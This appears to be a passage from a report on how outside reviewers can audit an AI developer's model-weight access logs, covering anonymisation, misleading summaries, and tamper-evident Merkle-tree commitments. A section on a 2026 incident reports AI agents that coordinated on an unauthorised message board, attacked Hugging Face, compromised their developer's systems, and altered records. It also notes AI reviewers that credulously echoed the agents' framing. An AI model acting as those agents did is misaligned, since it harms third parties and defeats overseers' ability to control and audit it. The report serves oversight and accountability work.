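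Aghili and colleagues recount that in 2006 the internet company AOL released 20 million searches without users' names, and people identified several of the users from their searches. Researchers also identified subscribers in a Netflix film-rating data set by comparing it with public reviews. A weight-access log covers far fewer people than either data set, so it takes fewer facts to identify someone in it.

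Coding network addresses involves a similar choice. *SDLog* (2025) describes a method in which addresses that start with the same binary digits get codes that also start with the same digits. A reviewer could then see that two machines were in the same part of the network, but a thief could reconstruct some of the network's structure. Codes that don't preserve these shared digits disclose less and would be enough for the svc-backup lead, because both accounts would still show the same coded address. The developer would have to add a label such as "staff laptop" for the reviewer to know that the address was a strange place for backup software. *SDLog* also notes that research has focused on network addresses and given little attention to machine names and file paths, which matter at least as much here.

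Replacing names with codes can also conceal wrongdoing. Suppose the engineer behind eng-212 also has an administrator account, adm-09, and used it to approve 12 of the 43 approved reads. If the log used real names, a reviewer could see that the same person had requested and approved access. If the developer codes each account separately, the log shows P17 making the requests and P52 approving them, which looks like a colleague properly supervising the engineer.

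The developer can avoid this by giving each person one code and adding a letter for each account, so the two become P17-a and P17-b. The reviewer then depends on the developer's list of who owns which account. It could check the list by choosing 20 codes at random and asking to see the staff records behind them on the developer's premises. The list won't help with shared accounts, where one code covers several people.

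Replacing names with codes makes a log less useful in practice. Of the 21 people in Aghili and colleagues' survey with experience of anonymising logs, 15 said it had a moderate or significant effect on usefulness, and only 12 thought their own methods protected sensitive information effectively. One respondent wanted a structured way to identify people again in unusual cases, such as criminal investigations. For a weight-access log, the developer could keep the table of codes and reveal the name behind a code such as P17 once the reviewer had shown why it mattered.

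### Staff and suppliers who already have the log

Supporters of raw access reply that the log is already less secret than opponents suggest. The developer's security staff have to read it, and if the developer rents storage or hires a company to monitor its systems, those suppliers may hold some of the same records. A reviewer would join many existing readers, probably with less access than a staff engineer.

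Insiders and suppliers do expose confidential information. Hurel and colleagues cite a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with stealing information about the company's AI data centres. They also describe a contractor that left instructions for work on Anthropic's models in a folder open to anyone, though nobody found evidence of malicious use. In August 2025, attackers stole login tokens belonging to the software supplier Salesloft and used them to take large amounts of data from its customers' Salesforce accounts.

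The argument that one more holder adds little risk when others already have the log is only partly convincing. If ten organisations hold the log and each has a 2% yearly chance of a breach, the chance of a leak is about 18% a year, and adding a reviewer raises it to about 20%. If only the developer holds the log, adding a reviewer raises the chance from 2% to about 4%. The increase is about two percentage points in both cases. The argument holds mainly when an attacker has probably obtained the log already.

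A developer that lets a monitoring company hold the full log off site would find it hard to justify refusing a reviewer who offers to read a coded version in the developer's building. Developers can also say that they need their suppliers, choose them, and can cancel their contracts, whereas a review is optional and the reviewer may publish criticism. But a reviewer's willingness to criticise isn't evidence that it will lose the log.

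## How selection and wording can make a prepared account misleading

A developer that gives outside reviewers a summary of its access log instead of the log itself can mislead them without writing anything false. The developer decides which records to count, what to compare them with and which results to put first. A reviewer who sees only the summary usually can't tell what the developer left out.

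### Three true summaries of one log

Suppose the developer of the invented log publishes one of these sentences about the quarter:

- "We approved 99.998% of all reads of our model weights."
- "Our staff had approval for 99.5% of their reads."
- "One account read our model weights 18 times without approval."

All of them are accurate, as long as the developer counts automated reads as approved because a standing permission covers them.

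The 99.998% figure is poor evidence that the approval rule works, because the rule applies only to people, who made 4,000 of the 1,048,576 reads. If the developer had approved none of those 4,000, it could still have reported 99.6%. A reader who sees the 99.998% figure will probably conclude that the rule almost never fails.

The 99.5% figure covers the right reads, but it still gives the reader no reason to ask about one particular account.

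The sentence about the 18 reads gives a much worse impression. It leaves out the account's 43 approved reads and the possibility that the account's owner repairs servers at night, so a reader may well suspect a theft. A developer is unlikely to choose this sentence, but a reviewer who wanted attention might.

### Five choices that shape a summary

The choice of denominator has perhaps the largest effect. Here are eng-212's 18 unapproved reads as a share of four different totals.

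| Compared with | Share |
|---|---|
| All reads in the quarter (1,048,576) | 0.0017% |
| All reads by people (4,000) | 0.45% |
| All reads by eng-212 (61) | 30% |
| All unapproved reads by people (20) | 90% |

The reporting period matters because problems often cluster in time. Suppose all 18 reads fell in the two weeks from 8 May, when people made about 600 reads. The approval rate would be 97% for those two weeks and 99.5% for the quarter. It would be 99.9% for the year if the other three quarters had the same number of reads and no exceptions. If the remaining two exceptions happened in April, a report on June alone could truthfully give a rate of 100%.

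A developer can also change the result by how it sorts records into categories. If it lists the 18 reads under "emergency maintenance", only two exceptions remain and the approval rate for human reads rises to 99.95%. The label may be correct, but the developer has decided for the reviewer whether those reads were maintenance, which is what the reviewer wanted to find out.

The number of exceptions depends on how the developer defines an exception. The developer might require approval before the read or accept it at any time. If a manager signed off 15 of the 18 reads a week later, the number of exceptions would fall from 20 to 5 under the looser rule. The developer could instead count all the unapproved reads by one account as a single incident, which would reduce the 20 exceptions to at most three.

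The order of presentation can make even a complete account misleading. A developer could open its report with the 99.998% figure and put the 18 reads in an appendix. The developer could fairly say it had disclosed everything, but many readers would never reach the appendix.

Each of these choices can have an honest reason. A yearly figure is less sensitive to one bad week, and grouping reads into incidents stops a single repair from looking like a dozen violations. So a reviewer can't infer bad intent from the choice alone. The danger is that the developer chooses after seeing the results. With only two options for each of the five choices, it can pick from up to 32 accurate accounts.

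### Why silence should count against a developer

According to an argument from economics, readers can protect themselves by assuming that a number is bad if the developer could easily have given it but left it out. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who may withhold information about his product. In equilibrium, when nobody can gain by behaving differently, buyers expect whatever he withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument the same year in a paper about warranties.

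Suppose readers know that the developer has counted the unapproved human reads in its log. It can withhold the count, but it can't publish a false one. Readers initially think that 0, 20 and 200 unapproved reads are equally likely, so their average estimate is about 73. A developer with 0 or 20 doesn't want people to think it has 73, so it publishes. Readers know this and conclude that a silent developer has 200, so a developer with 200 gains nothing by staying silent.

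With more possible counts, the reasoning takes more steps. Readers judge each developer that withholds its count by the average of all those that do, so the best developer in that group always has a reason to disclose. Once it does, the group's average gets worse, and the next-best developer has the same reason. This continues until only the worst developer is still withholding its count.

If the argument held in practice, outsiders would have much less need to search the log. They could ask for each number that mattered and assume the worst about any that the developer withheld.

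But this argument works only if readers know that the developer has the number. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that a company with bad news can stay silent if investors think it may have no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* likewise finds that the argument fails when the audience is unsure how much the speaker knows. It gives the example of Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general whose motives as a witness remained unclear years later.

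A developer may honestly have no count of unapproved reads, perhaps because it didn't record every read or never matched its approvals with the log. Suppose there is a 30% chance that no count exists, whatever the true number of exceptions. Developers that know they have 0 or 20 exceptions still publish. That leaves two kinds of silent developer:

- Those with no count make up 30% of all developers and have about 73 exceptions on average.
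- Those hiding a count of 200 make up a third of the other 70%, or about 23% of all developers.

Readers who understand this should estimate that a silent developer has (0.30 × 73.3 + 0.233 × 200) ÷ 0.533, or about 129, exceptions. A developer with 200 exceptions now gains by staying silent. Developers that never counted are worse off, because readers also estimate 129 exceptions for them when their true average is 73.

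The estimate changes with the chance that no count exists.

| Chance that no count exists | Exceptions readers should expect from a silent developer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 200 |
| 5% | 183 |
| 30% | 129 |
| 60% | 96 |

A developer can cite security to hide unfavorable numbers. If readers believe that some developers with good numbers would withhold them for fear of helping attackers, a developer with bad numbers can give the same reason, and readers can't tell from the refusal alone that its numbers are bad.

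Real summaries also usually include some relevant information. A developer that publishes only the 99.5% figure leaves out how the exceptions divide between accounts. Readers can draw a conclusion from that omission only if they notice it, and the published figure makes it easier to overlook.

### An experiment on trusting readers

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people reason as the theory predicts. In its laboratory game, one player knew the quality of something and could either report it verifiably or say nothing, and the other player had to respond. The researchers also asked both players about their beliefs to learn why the players acted as they did.

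The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the uninformed players to respond, and these expectations were correct on average. Many uninformed players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. According to the 2015 version of *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, the informed players disclosed less often than the theory predicts.

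So the players who withheld bad news seem to have judged their audience well. In the invented example, silence helps the worst developer more when the reader is trusting. A sceptical reader estimates that a silent developer has 129 exceptions, 71 fewer than the worst developer's 200. A reader who learns nothing from silence keeps an estimate of 73, which is 127 too low.

A professional reviewer should do better than the players in a laboratory game, because suspicion is part of the job. But a reviewer who works only from summaries seldom finds out what a developer left out, and without feedback may never learn how to interpret a gap. Searching the original log from time to time, even at a few developers, would provide that feedback. A column on the economics site VoxEU argues that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". Someone who had compared summaries with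 logs could help readers of security reports do the same.

### How OpenAI's choice of records affected an investigation

Selection can matter a great deal even when a company cooperates. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

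The researchers were in much the same position as a reviewer who receives an extract, because OpenAI held an enormous number of records and decided which ones they saw. However, they were not reviewing weight security, and agent transcripts are very different from weight-access logs.

OpenAI also set the scope. The agreed dates ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the researchers saw were from 7 July or later. OpenAI explained that an AI model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

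Within those dates, the researchers could answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the investigation covered only a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important for judging the incident's severity. OpenAI's dates suit a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but someone studying how far the agents got inside OpenAI would have chosen later dates.

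The researchers expected to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits. Their timeline appendix records what they received each time and how their understanding changed.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI chose them | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | By searching for signs of the intrusion | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | As before | A better account of the agents' reasoning, but great uncertainty about how sophisticated their coordination was |
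| 15–16 August | A further set of 1,196, partly overlapping the first | By a simple search for the name of the main message board | A history of the agents' joint projects and a fuller sequence of events |

On the second visit, the researchers tested the set of 285 by drawing 100 messages at random from the message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers found the writer of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with roughly 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the activity.

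The researchers wrote in their draft that they might be missing important events. On 12 August, OpenAI sent them its estimate and invited them back to see a more complete set. They drew another 100 messages at random, found the exact action behind 93, and traced six more to agents in the set. Some transcripts were missing parts, so they concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

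The researchers changed several conclusions after seeing the fuller set. They could now see who had written and read particular messages, and could work out how large groups of agents had divided up their work. They also found that a recurring term in the messages, which they had taken for a stage of some project, was an agent's name and usually referred to an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others. They learned that agents had altered parts of some of the records. Ajeya Cotra of METR told The Indian Express that the team's view "changed in big ways" over its six days on site, and that the team understood the agents' complex organisation only on the last day.

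Nobody has shown that OpenAI chose the early transcripts to mislead anyone. Searching for signs of intrusion is a sensible way to start investigating a break-in, and OpenAI's staff helped measure how much was missing. Even so, its reviewers received less than a third of the relevant activity. A developer that searched its access log for signs of theft and handed over the matching records could easily leave out relevant activity too. The extract might include eng-212's reads at two in the morning but omit svc-backup, because nobody had thought to treat backups as suspicious.

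Leaving out a field can limit a reviewer as much as leaving out records. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those in the time available, so the researchers estimated them from clues in the transcripts. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

The researchers could request more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. On 3 August, they proposed a broader set of records so they could be more confident that they had seen everything relevant. OpenAI kept to the existing set, saying that the rest would take substantial time to assemble. With direct query access, the researchers might have run the simple search for the message board's name on their first visit. They could not have known that it was the right search until they understood the board's importance,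 but they could have tried it without having to persuade anyone.

### When the reviewer depends on summaries too

The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts but could not read most of them, because many were millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in six days. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could only spot-check.

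Some of that analysis was wrong. One AI agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues also found that the AI readers often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

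Hjalmar Wijk of METR told The Indian Express that the dominant problem was that the AI analysis was "very credulous". Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who wrote that the results were often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one.

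A weight-access log should be much easier to analyse. Its records have fixed fields, so a short query can count every unapproved human read without anyone interpreting a narrative. A reviewer might still want AI help with the repair tickets and staff messages that explain those reads. The reviewer would then be relying on another prepared summary, but one it had commissioned and could check against the originals.

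OpenAI published its own report on the same day as the researchers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report covered the incident from the events before the attack to the days after it. But it left out the prompt OpenAI had given the agents, and it included no code and none of the real messages OpenAI's staff had shown at a conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face's report was a few pages shorter but included code and evidence from its systems.

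Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. The public therefore has a detailed outside account of about a week in July, but depends mainly on what OpenAI has chosen to say about the months before that week and the later compromise of its systems.

### The Facebook users missing from a research data set

In the Hugging Face case, the researchers suspected early on that their records were incomplete, but people can also work with incomplete data without suspecting it. In 2021, Facebook acknowledged that data it had given to academics who study misinformation left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not detect.

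Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed the problem when he found that the data did not match Facebook's published report on its most widely viewed content. Facebook blamed a technical error and apologised, and nobody has proved that it intended to mislead.

The error still mattered because the missing users differed from the others. Researchers using this data could present a finding about politically engaged people as a finding about everyone. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the same people would have been missing.

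Giglietto found the error without access to Facebook's internal systems because the company had described the same activity twice. A reviewer of weight security could look for similar overlaps. If a developer reports 4,000 human reads in one document and its ticketing system shows 4,600 approved requests in the same quarter, the difference needs an explanation. Engineers may not have used every approval, or the log may be missing some reads. Outsiders cannot make this comparison if the developer publishes only one set of figures.

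### Measures agreed before the results

The simplest protection against a misleading account is to decide what to report and how to word it before anyone knows the results. Apollo Research did something like this in November 2026 for its assessment of OpenAI's models. According to thezvi, it announced four claims that it would test, including that training had not given models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. It also promised to list in its reports the questions it could not assess. Readers can later compare the reports with the announcement to see whether anything is missing.

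For a weight-access log, the developer and the reviewer could agree on a short form before each quarter begins. The form would set the dates covered, define an exception as a read by a person without prior approval, and require the totals behind every percentage. For the invented log, the form would contain these entries.

| Required entry | Invented log |
|---|---|
| All reads | 1,048,576 |
| Reads by automated services | 1,044,576 |
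| Reads by people | 4,000 |
| Human reads with no approval at the time | 20 |
| Largest number of these by one account | 18 |
| Storage locations for weights where nobody had switched on read recording | 0 |

The form contains no names or addresses, so a thief would learn much less from it than from the log. It would also keep the 99.998% figure from misleading readers, because anyone could see what the figure was based on. The last entry matters for the disclosure argument because a developer that must confirm it recorded every read can no longer leave readers wondering whether a count exists.

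A weakness of a fixed form is that the developer knows what the reviewer will measure. The developer could reduce the exceptions to zero by having software approve every request automatically. The reviewer should therefore ask how the approvals work and hold back a few questions until the quarter is over. The reviewer also needs a way to follow up on a surprise such as the svc-backup reads.

### Samples that the reviewer chooses

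If the reviewer selects the records for an extract at random, the developer can't pick flattering examples. But the sample will still miss any read of the weights that wasn't logged.

The test with 100 messages suggests a way around this. The researchers drew their sample from the message board and looked for matches in the transcripts, so they could discover that transcripts were missing. A reviewer of weight security could draw 100 approved requests from the ticketing system and look for the reads that should have followed. Some requests will have no matching read because the engineer changed their mind, but if 30 of the 100 have none, the log may well be incomplete. This method would not catch unapproved reads, which have no request in the ticketing system. To find those, the reviewer would need records from another source, such as the network equipment in front of the storage.

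Reviewers would also benefit from sampling whatever the developer has set aside as irrelevant. OpenAI's copy of the message board came from a store of about 20 million entries, and the researchers received the 1.2 million that began with the agents' usual prefix. They examined the other 18.8 million with an OpenAI employee and confirmed that these did not look like deliberate messages. A reviewer could similarly draw some of the 1,044,576 automated reads at random and ask the developer to show that a machine made them.

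### Drawing conclusions from a refusal

If a developer refuses to fill in an entry or provide a sample, the reviewer can draw the adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues recommend and treat the refusal as a sign that the missing evidence is unfavourable. Milgrom's buyers reason the same way.

Innocent developers sometimes refuse too, so a reviewer can infer more from a refusal by ruling out innocent explanations beforehand. If the reviewer asks for the count before the quarter begins and the developer agrees to keep one, the developer can't easily claim later that it never counted. In the worked example, cutting the chance of a missing count from 30% to 5% raises the estimate for a silent developer from 129 exceptions to 183, so the developer with 200 gains very little by refusing.

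If the developer objects on security grounds, the reviewer can offer to look at the number on the developer's premises or to let an outside accountant confirm it. A developer might reasonably turn down one of these offers. If it turns down both, and the number would reveal no names or addresses, it is hard to believe that security is the only reason.

An adverse inference can still be unfair to a particular developer. In the example with a 30% chance of a missing count, more than half of the silent developers have nothing to hide and never counted. A reviewer should therefore avoid reporting a refusal as proof of unapproved access, and instead publish the exact question, the developer's reason for refusing and the alternatives it offered. If the developer of the invented log declined to give the largest number of unapproved reads by one account, the reviewer could say so beside the 99.5%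 figure.

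## Binding a summary to the log with cryptographic commitments

Agreed forms and random samples help a reviewer only if the log doesn't change while the developer answers. A developer that learned which records the reviewer wanted could first alter them to match the summary. The developer can rule this out by publishing a commitment, a short value calculated from the whole log. Nobody can work out the records from this value, but anyone who later receives a record can check whether it was in the log when the developer published the value.

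### Building the commitment

The developer starts with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a fixed-length value called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one character of a record gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer that has published a record's hash therefore can't later pass off a different record as the original.

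Access records are predictable, so a thief who has only the hash of a record could recover its contents by guessing. Suppose the thief has the hash of one read and can work out most of the fields. Trying every combination of 80 accounts and ten addresses at each second of a 91-day quarter takes about 6.3 billion guesses, which a good graphics card can make within seconds. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random value to each record before hashing it and keeps the value secret. The thief would then have to guess that value too, and a 256-bit value has far too many possibilities to try.

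The developer next combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, forming a Merkle tree. Here is one for four records.

```
                  top value
                 /         \
               A             B
             /   \         /   \
           H1     H2     H3     H4
           |      |      |      |
        record  record record record
           1      2      3      4
```

H3 is the hash of record 3 with its random value, B is the hash of H3 and H4 together, and the top value is the hash of A and B. The developer gives the top value to an outside party at fixed intervals, such as every hour, and keeps everything else.

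Suppose record 3 is the read by eng-212 at 02:17 on 14 May, and the reviewer asks to see it. The developer hands over the record's text, its random value, and the hashes H4 and A. The reviewer calculates H3 from the record and its random value, then B from H3 and H4, then the top value from A and B. If the result matches the value published in May, the record was in the log in exactly this form. If someone has since changed "none" to an approval number, the result won't match. The reviewer learns nothing about the other three records, because H4 and A are only hashes.

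Proving that a record belongs to a log of four records takes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. The invented log has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, so the developer needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total, to prove that any one record belongs to it.

An older method, the hash chain, is much less practical. Each hash in a chain covers the new record and the previous hash, so checking an old record means working through everything logged since. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that a chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event belongs to a log of 80 million, compared with about 3 kilobytes for their tree. Their prototype could add 1,750 events a second on one processor core. At that rate, it would log the invented quarter's events in ten minutes.

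The tree needs to mark records differently from pairs of hashes, because otherwise a cheat might present a pair of hashes as if it were a record. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses essentially the same trees as Crosby and Wallach. The experimental specification for its second version, *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), puts a 0 in front of each record before hashing it and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes. *Revisiting Bitcoin's Merkle Tree Security* (2025) reports that attackers can exploit a design flaw in Bitcoin's tree to "prove" that a nonexistent transaction took place.

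### Proving that the log has only grown

The log keeps growing, so the developer has to publish new top values. The developer could try to drop eng-212's reads in June and publish the top value of a new tree without them. To show that it hasn't, it provides a consistency proof, which shows that the later log contains everything in the earlier one, unchanged and in the same order.

If the four-record log grows to eight records, the old tree becomes the left half of the new one, and its top value becomes one of the two hashes just below the new top. The developer supplies the other hash, for the right half. Anyone who kept the old top value can hash the two together and check that the result matches the new top value.

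The proof takes a few more hashes when the old log doesn't fill one side of the tree. Laurie and colleagues show that it takes four hashes when a log grows from three records to seven. By their formula, a consistency proof for the invented log takes at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

Consistency proofs also expose deletions that a reviewer couldn't detect from a full copy of the log. If the developer published a top value after eng-212's 18 unapproved reads, it can't produce a valid consistency proof from that value to a later log that omits those reads.

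Likewise, an intruder who takes over the logging computer can write false records from then on, but can't alter earlier ones without breaking the link to a top value that someone outside already holds. This works only if somebody checks the commitments. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log's operator can freely tamper with records if it knows nobody will ever audit the commitment covering them.

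### Why outsiders must compare top values

A dishonest developer could keep two logs. It could send a government reviewer the top values of a log without the 18 reads, and send its insurer the top values of the complete log. The developer would only add entries to each log from month to month, so both recipients would receive valid consistency proofs. They would discover the deception only by comparing their top values.

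Crosby and Wallach suggest two ways to compare top values. The people who receive the values can pass them on to one another, which cryptographers call gossip, or the log's operator can publish each value where everyone sees the same one. Crosby and Wallach also assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that showing different people different versions of a log can defeat the checks in their specification. They left gossip undefined because research on it was still under way, and said that users must treat each log as a trusted third party in the meantime.

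The problem should be easier to solve for a weight-access log than for website certificates, because far fewer people need the top values. A developer could send each one to three or four outside witnesses, such as an accounting firm, a university and a government institute, or print it in a newspaper. Each witness would record when the value arrived and check the consistency proof. The developer would sign every value, so it could not plausibly deny having issued two conflicting ones for the same number of records.

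Unlike other outside holders, witnesses don't add to the risk of a leak. A thief who broke into a witness's computer would find only a list of 32-byte values and the number of records at each hour. That number might interest a competitor because it rises with customer demand, but the developer could disguise it by adding dummy records.

### What cloud storage already provides

A developer that rents storage may already have a simpler version of this scheme. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains that CloudTrail, the company's logging service, hashes every log file it delivers. Every hour it creates and signs a digest file that lists the past hour's log files and their hashes. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest also contains the previous digest's signature, so the digests form a chain. A customer can use the digests to show that nobody has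 changed or deleted a log file, or that no files were delivered during a particular period.

CloudTrail's signature makes this evidence stronger than a hash the developer calculates itself, because the developer would have to forge the signature or get help from someone at AWS to hide a deletion. Reviewers can also check the files without AWS's software. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* notes that CloudTrail uses openly available algorithms, so anyone can build a tool to do this.

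The digests are less useful for showing a reviewer only a few records, because each hash covers a whole file and the reviewer needs every record in that file to check one. The customer can also turn the feature off, although AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* says it is on by default for new logs set up through the web console. A reviewer could ask for a copy of each digest as it appears, about 2,200 in a quarter, and would then notice if the digests stopped.

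Brundage and colleagues call on philanthropists, governments and AI companies to fund research and pilot projects that would make their top two assurance levels feasible. The highest level extends tamper-evident logging to a whole company. A developer could start sooner by making only its weight-access log tamper-evident. This would be a much smaller job, and the method has been public since 2009.

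### Binding a total

Opening individual records can't confirm a total. If the developer reports 20 unapproved human reads and opens all 20, the reviewer knows there were at least 20, but not whether the unopened records contain more.

The developer can bind the total number of unapproved human reads by storing a count at every node in the tree. Each record of an unapproved human read has a count of 1, and every other record has a count of 0. Each node above the records holds the sum of the two counts below it, so the top node holds the total. *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities* (Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues, 2020) describes how companies that hold customers' money can use such trees. For example, a cryptocurrency exchange publishes the total it owes, and each customer checks that the total includes their own balance.

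The first scheme of this kind, which Gregory Maxwell proposed in 2014, had a serious flaw because the hash at each point covered the sum of the two counts below it but not each count separately. Suppose records 2 and 3 in the four-record tree are unapproved reads, so the true total is 2. A dishonest developer could publish a total of 1 and open the two records like this.

| Record opened | Count at A | Count at B | Total |
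|---|---|---|---|
| Record 2 | 1, which the reviewer calculates | 0, which the developer supplies | 1 |
| Record 3 | 0, which the developer supplies | 1, which the reviewer calculates | 1 |

Both openings match the published hash, because that hash covers only the total of 1 and the hashes at A and B. Anyone who compared the openings would see that the developer had given A two different counts, but each customer of an exchange sees only their own opening. The same method works at every level of the tree, so a developer with 20 unapproved reads could report a total of 1 and still pass any single check.

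Including both counts in the hash fixes this flaw. If v₁ and v₂ are the two counts and h₁ and h₂ are the two hashes below, the insecure version hashes (v₁ + v₂, h₁, h₂) and the secure version hashes (v₁, v₂, h₁, h₂). The developer must then choose one count for A and one for B before it publishes the top value. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 design already tied each branch's data to that branch's own hash, so it doesn't have this flaw.

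Even the repaired tree binds the total only if three conditions hold. Every count must be zero or more, because a hidden record with a count of −19 would reduce a total of 20 exceptions to 1. Everyone must receive the same top value. Most importantly, someone must check each count against its record. If an unapproved read carries a count of 0, the sums still add up, and only a person who opens that record will notice.

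At an exchange, customers do this checking because they want their money. Nobody has the same motive to check a weight-access log, and the person behind eng-212 may not want those 18 reads counted, so the reviewer would have to do the checking. Exchanges have a similar problem. *Mitigating Collusions in Proofs of Liabilities* (2026) argues that existing schemes fail when the company colludes with one of its users, and proposes a design that can catch a dishonest company without users' cooperation.

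The tree also protects only against understated totals, because Chalkias and colleagues assume that the company has no reason to overstate them. That assumption holds for unapproved reads but not for the 4,000 human reads, because a developer could improve its approval rate by counting some automated reads as human. The reviewer therefore has to check whether the total for human reads is too high as well as whether it is too low.

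For a log this small, the reviewer could instead compute the totals. The developer would attach a label such as "human, approved" to each record's hash, include the label in the tree, and give the reviewer all 1,048,576 hashes (about 34 megabytes) and their labels. The reviewer could then rebuild the tree, compare its top with the published value, and count the labels. Chalkias and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for exchanges, in which an auditor sees every balance and adds them up. With the access log, the reviewer would get exact totals without seeing any names or addresses, but would still have to check whether the labels were true.

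### Proving that a list is complete

A reviewer who knows there were 20 unapproved reads will probably want to see all of them. Crosby and Wallach extended their tree so that a log's operator can prove that a list of such records is complete. The logging software flags certain records, along with every point in the tree that has a flagged record below it. To produce the list, the developer follows the flags down from the top and supplies only hashes for the branches it skips. The reviewer checks that none of the skipped branches is flagged. For 20 flagged reads in the invented log, this takes at most 400 hashes, or about 13 kilobytes.

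The same method works for other properties of a read, such as which account made it or whether it fell within a range of times. With 80 accounts, each point in the tree could carry 80 yes-or-no marks, one per account, and the developer could then prove that it had handed over all 61 reads marked as eng-212's.

But the developer has to choose these properties when it creates the log. A reviewer who finds that eng-212 worked from 10.8.41.7 will want to know who else used that address. If the developer didn't mark the tree by address, it can't prove that its answer is complete, and the reviewer might never learn about svc-backup. A reviewer with direct query access could search the log for the address.

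Flags can also help a developer that doesn't want to keep every record forever. It could agree with the reviewer to delete automated reads after a year and keep all human ones. The tree would then prove that every deleted branch contained only records flagged as automated. Crosby and Wallach tested this on 4 million events from their department's servers by deleting everything except the events from one machine. They could discard about 98% of the events and 95% of the tree. A reviewer should finish any checks that depend on the old records before the developer deletes them, because the developer can't open them afterward.

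### Mistakes in practice

Designers of these trees have made repeated mistakes, even though the trees look simple. In slides on the history of such schemes, Falzon, El Khiyaoui and colleagues list a 2018 repair of Maxwell's scheme that revealed how many users an exchange had. The 2020 proposal by Chalkias and colleagues hid this number with padding, but the padding method was flawed. A 2021 version fixed the flaw but made the proofs longer.

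Several high-profile exchanges have also implemented their proofs incorrectly, as Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji (2022) found in *Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges*. Some used SHA-1, an outdated hash function, or cut their hashes to 8 bytes. With hashes that short, an attacker can expect to find two different records with the same hash after a few billion attempts. Other errors included feeding the wrong data into the tree and failing to give each user a unique identifier. If two customers have the same identifier and balance, a dishonest exchange can show both of them the same entry and count only one of the two balances.

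An AI developer could make the same errors, so someone should examine its software before anyone relies on the proofs. Reviewers should also insist on a published design, because a flaw like the one in Maxwell's scheme is hard to notice from the proofs alone.

### How many records to open

Suppose the developer claims that every human read had approval and labels the records accordingly. The reviewer tests this by opening a random sample of the 4,000 human-read records. If t of the N records contradict the claim and the reviewer opens k, the chance of missing all t is at most ((N − k) ÷ N)ᵗ. With 20 such records among the 4,000, opening 557 lowers this bound to 5%.

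| Group sampled | Size | Bad records | Openings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads by people | 4,000 | 20 | 557 |
| All reads | 1,048,576 | 20 | About 146,000 |

The reviewer has to open about 14% of either group. The reviewer is looking for 20 particular records, which get harder to find as the group around them grows. An opinion poll can use a sample of a thousand for either a city or a country because it estimates a percentage.

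A computer can easily handle the calculations. The hashes needed to open 557 records take up about 360 kilobytes, and those for 146,000 take up about 93 megabytes. The developer is more likely to object to what the opened records reveal. If the 80 people with access each made about 50 reads, a sample of 557 would almost certainly include at least one read by each of them, so sampling would do little to keep the developer's list of staff private.

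The developer can avoid this by committing to each field separately. The invented record has eight fields, so the developer can hash each one with its own random value and combine the eight hashes in a small tree, whose top hash replaces the record's hash. This adds three levels, and proving the content of one field takes 23 hashes, or 736 bytes. The reviewer could then check the approval field of all 557 reads and ask for names and addresses only where that field is "none".

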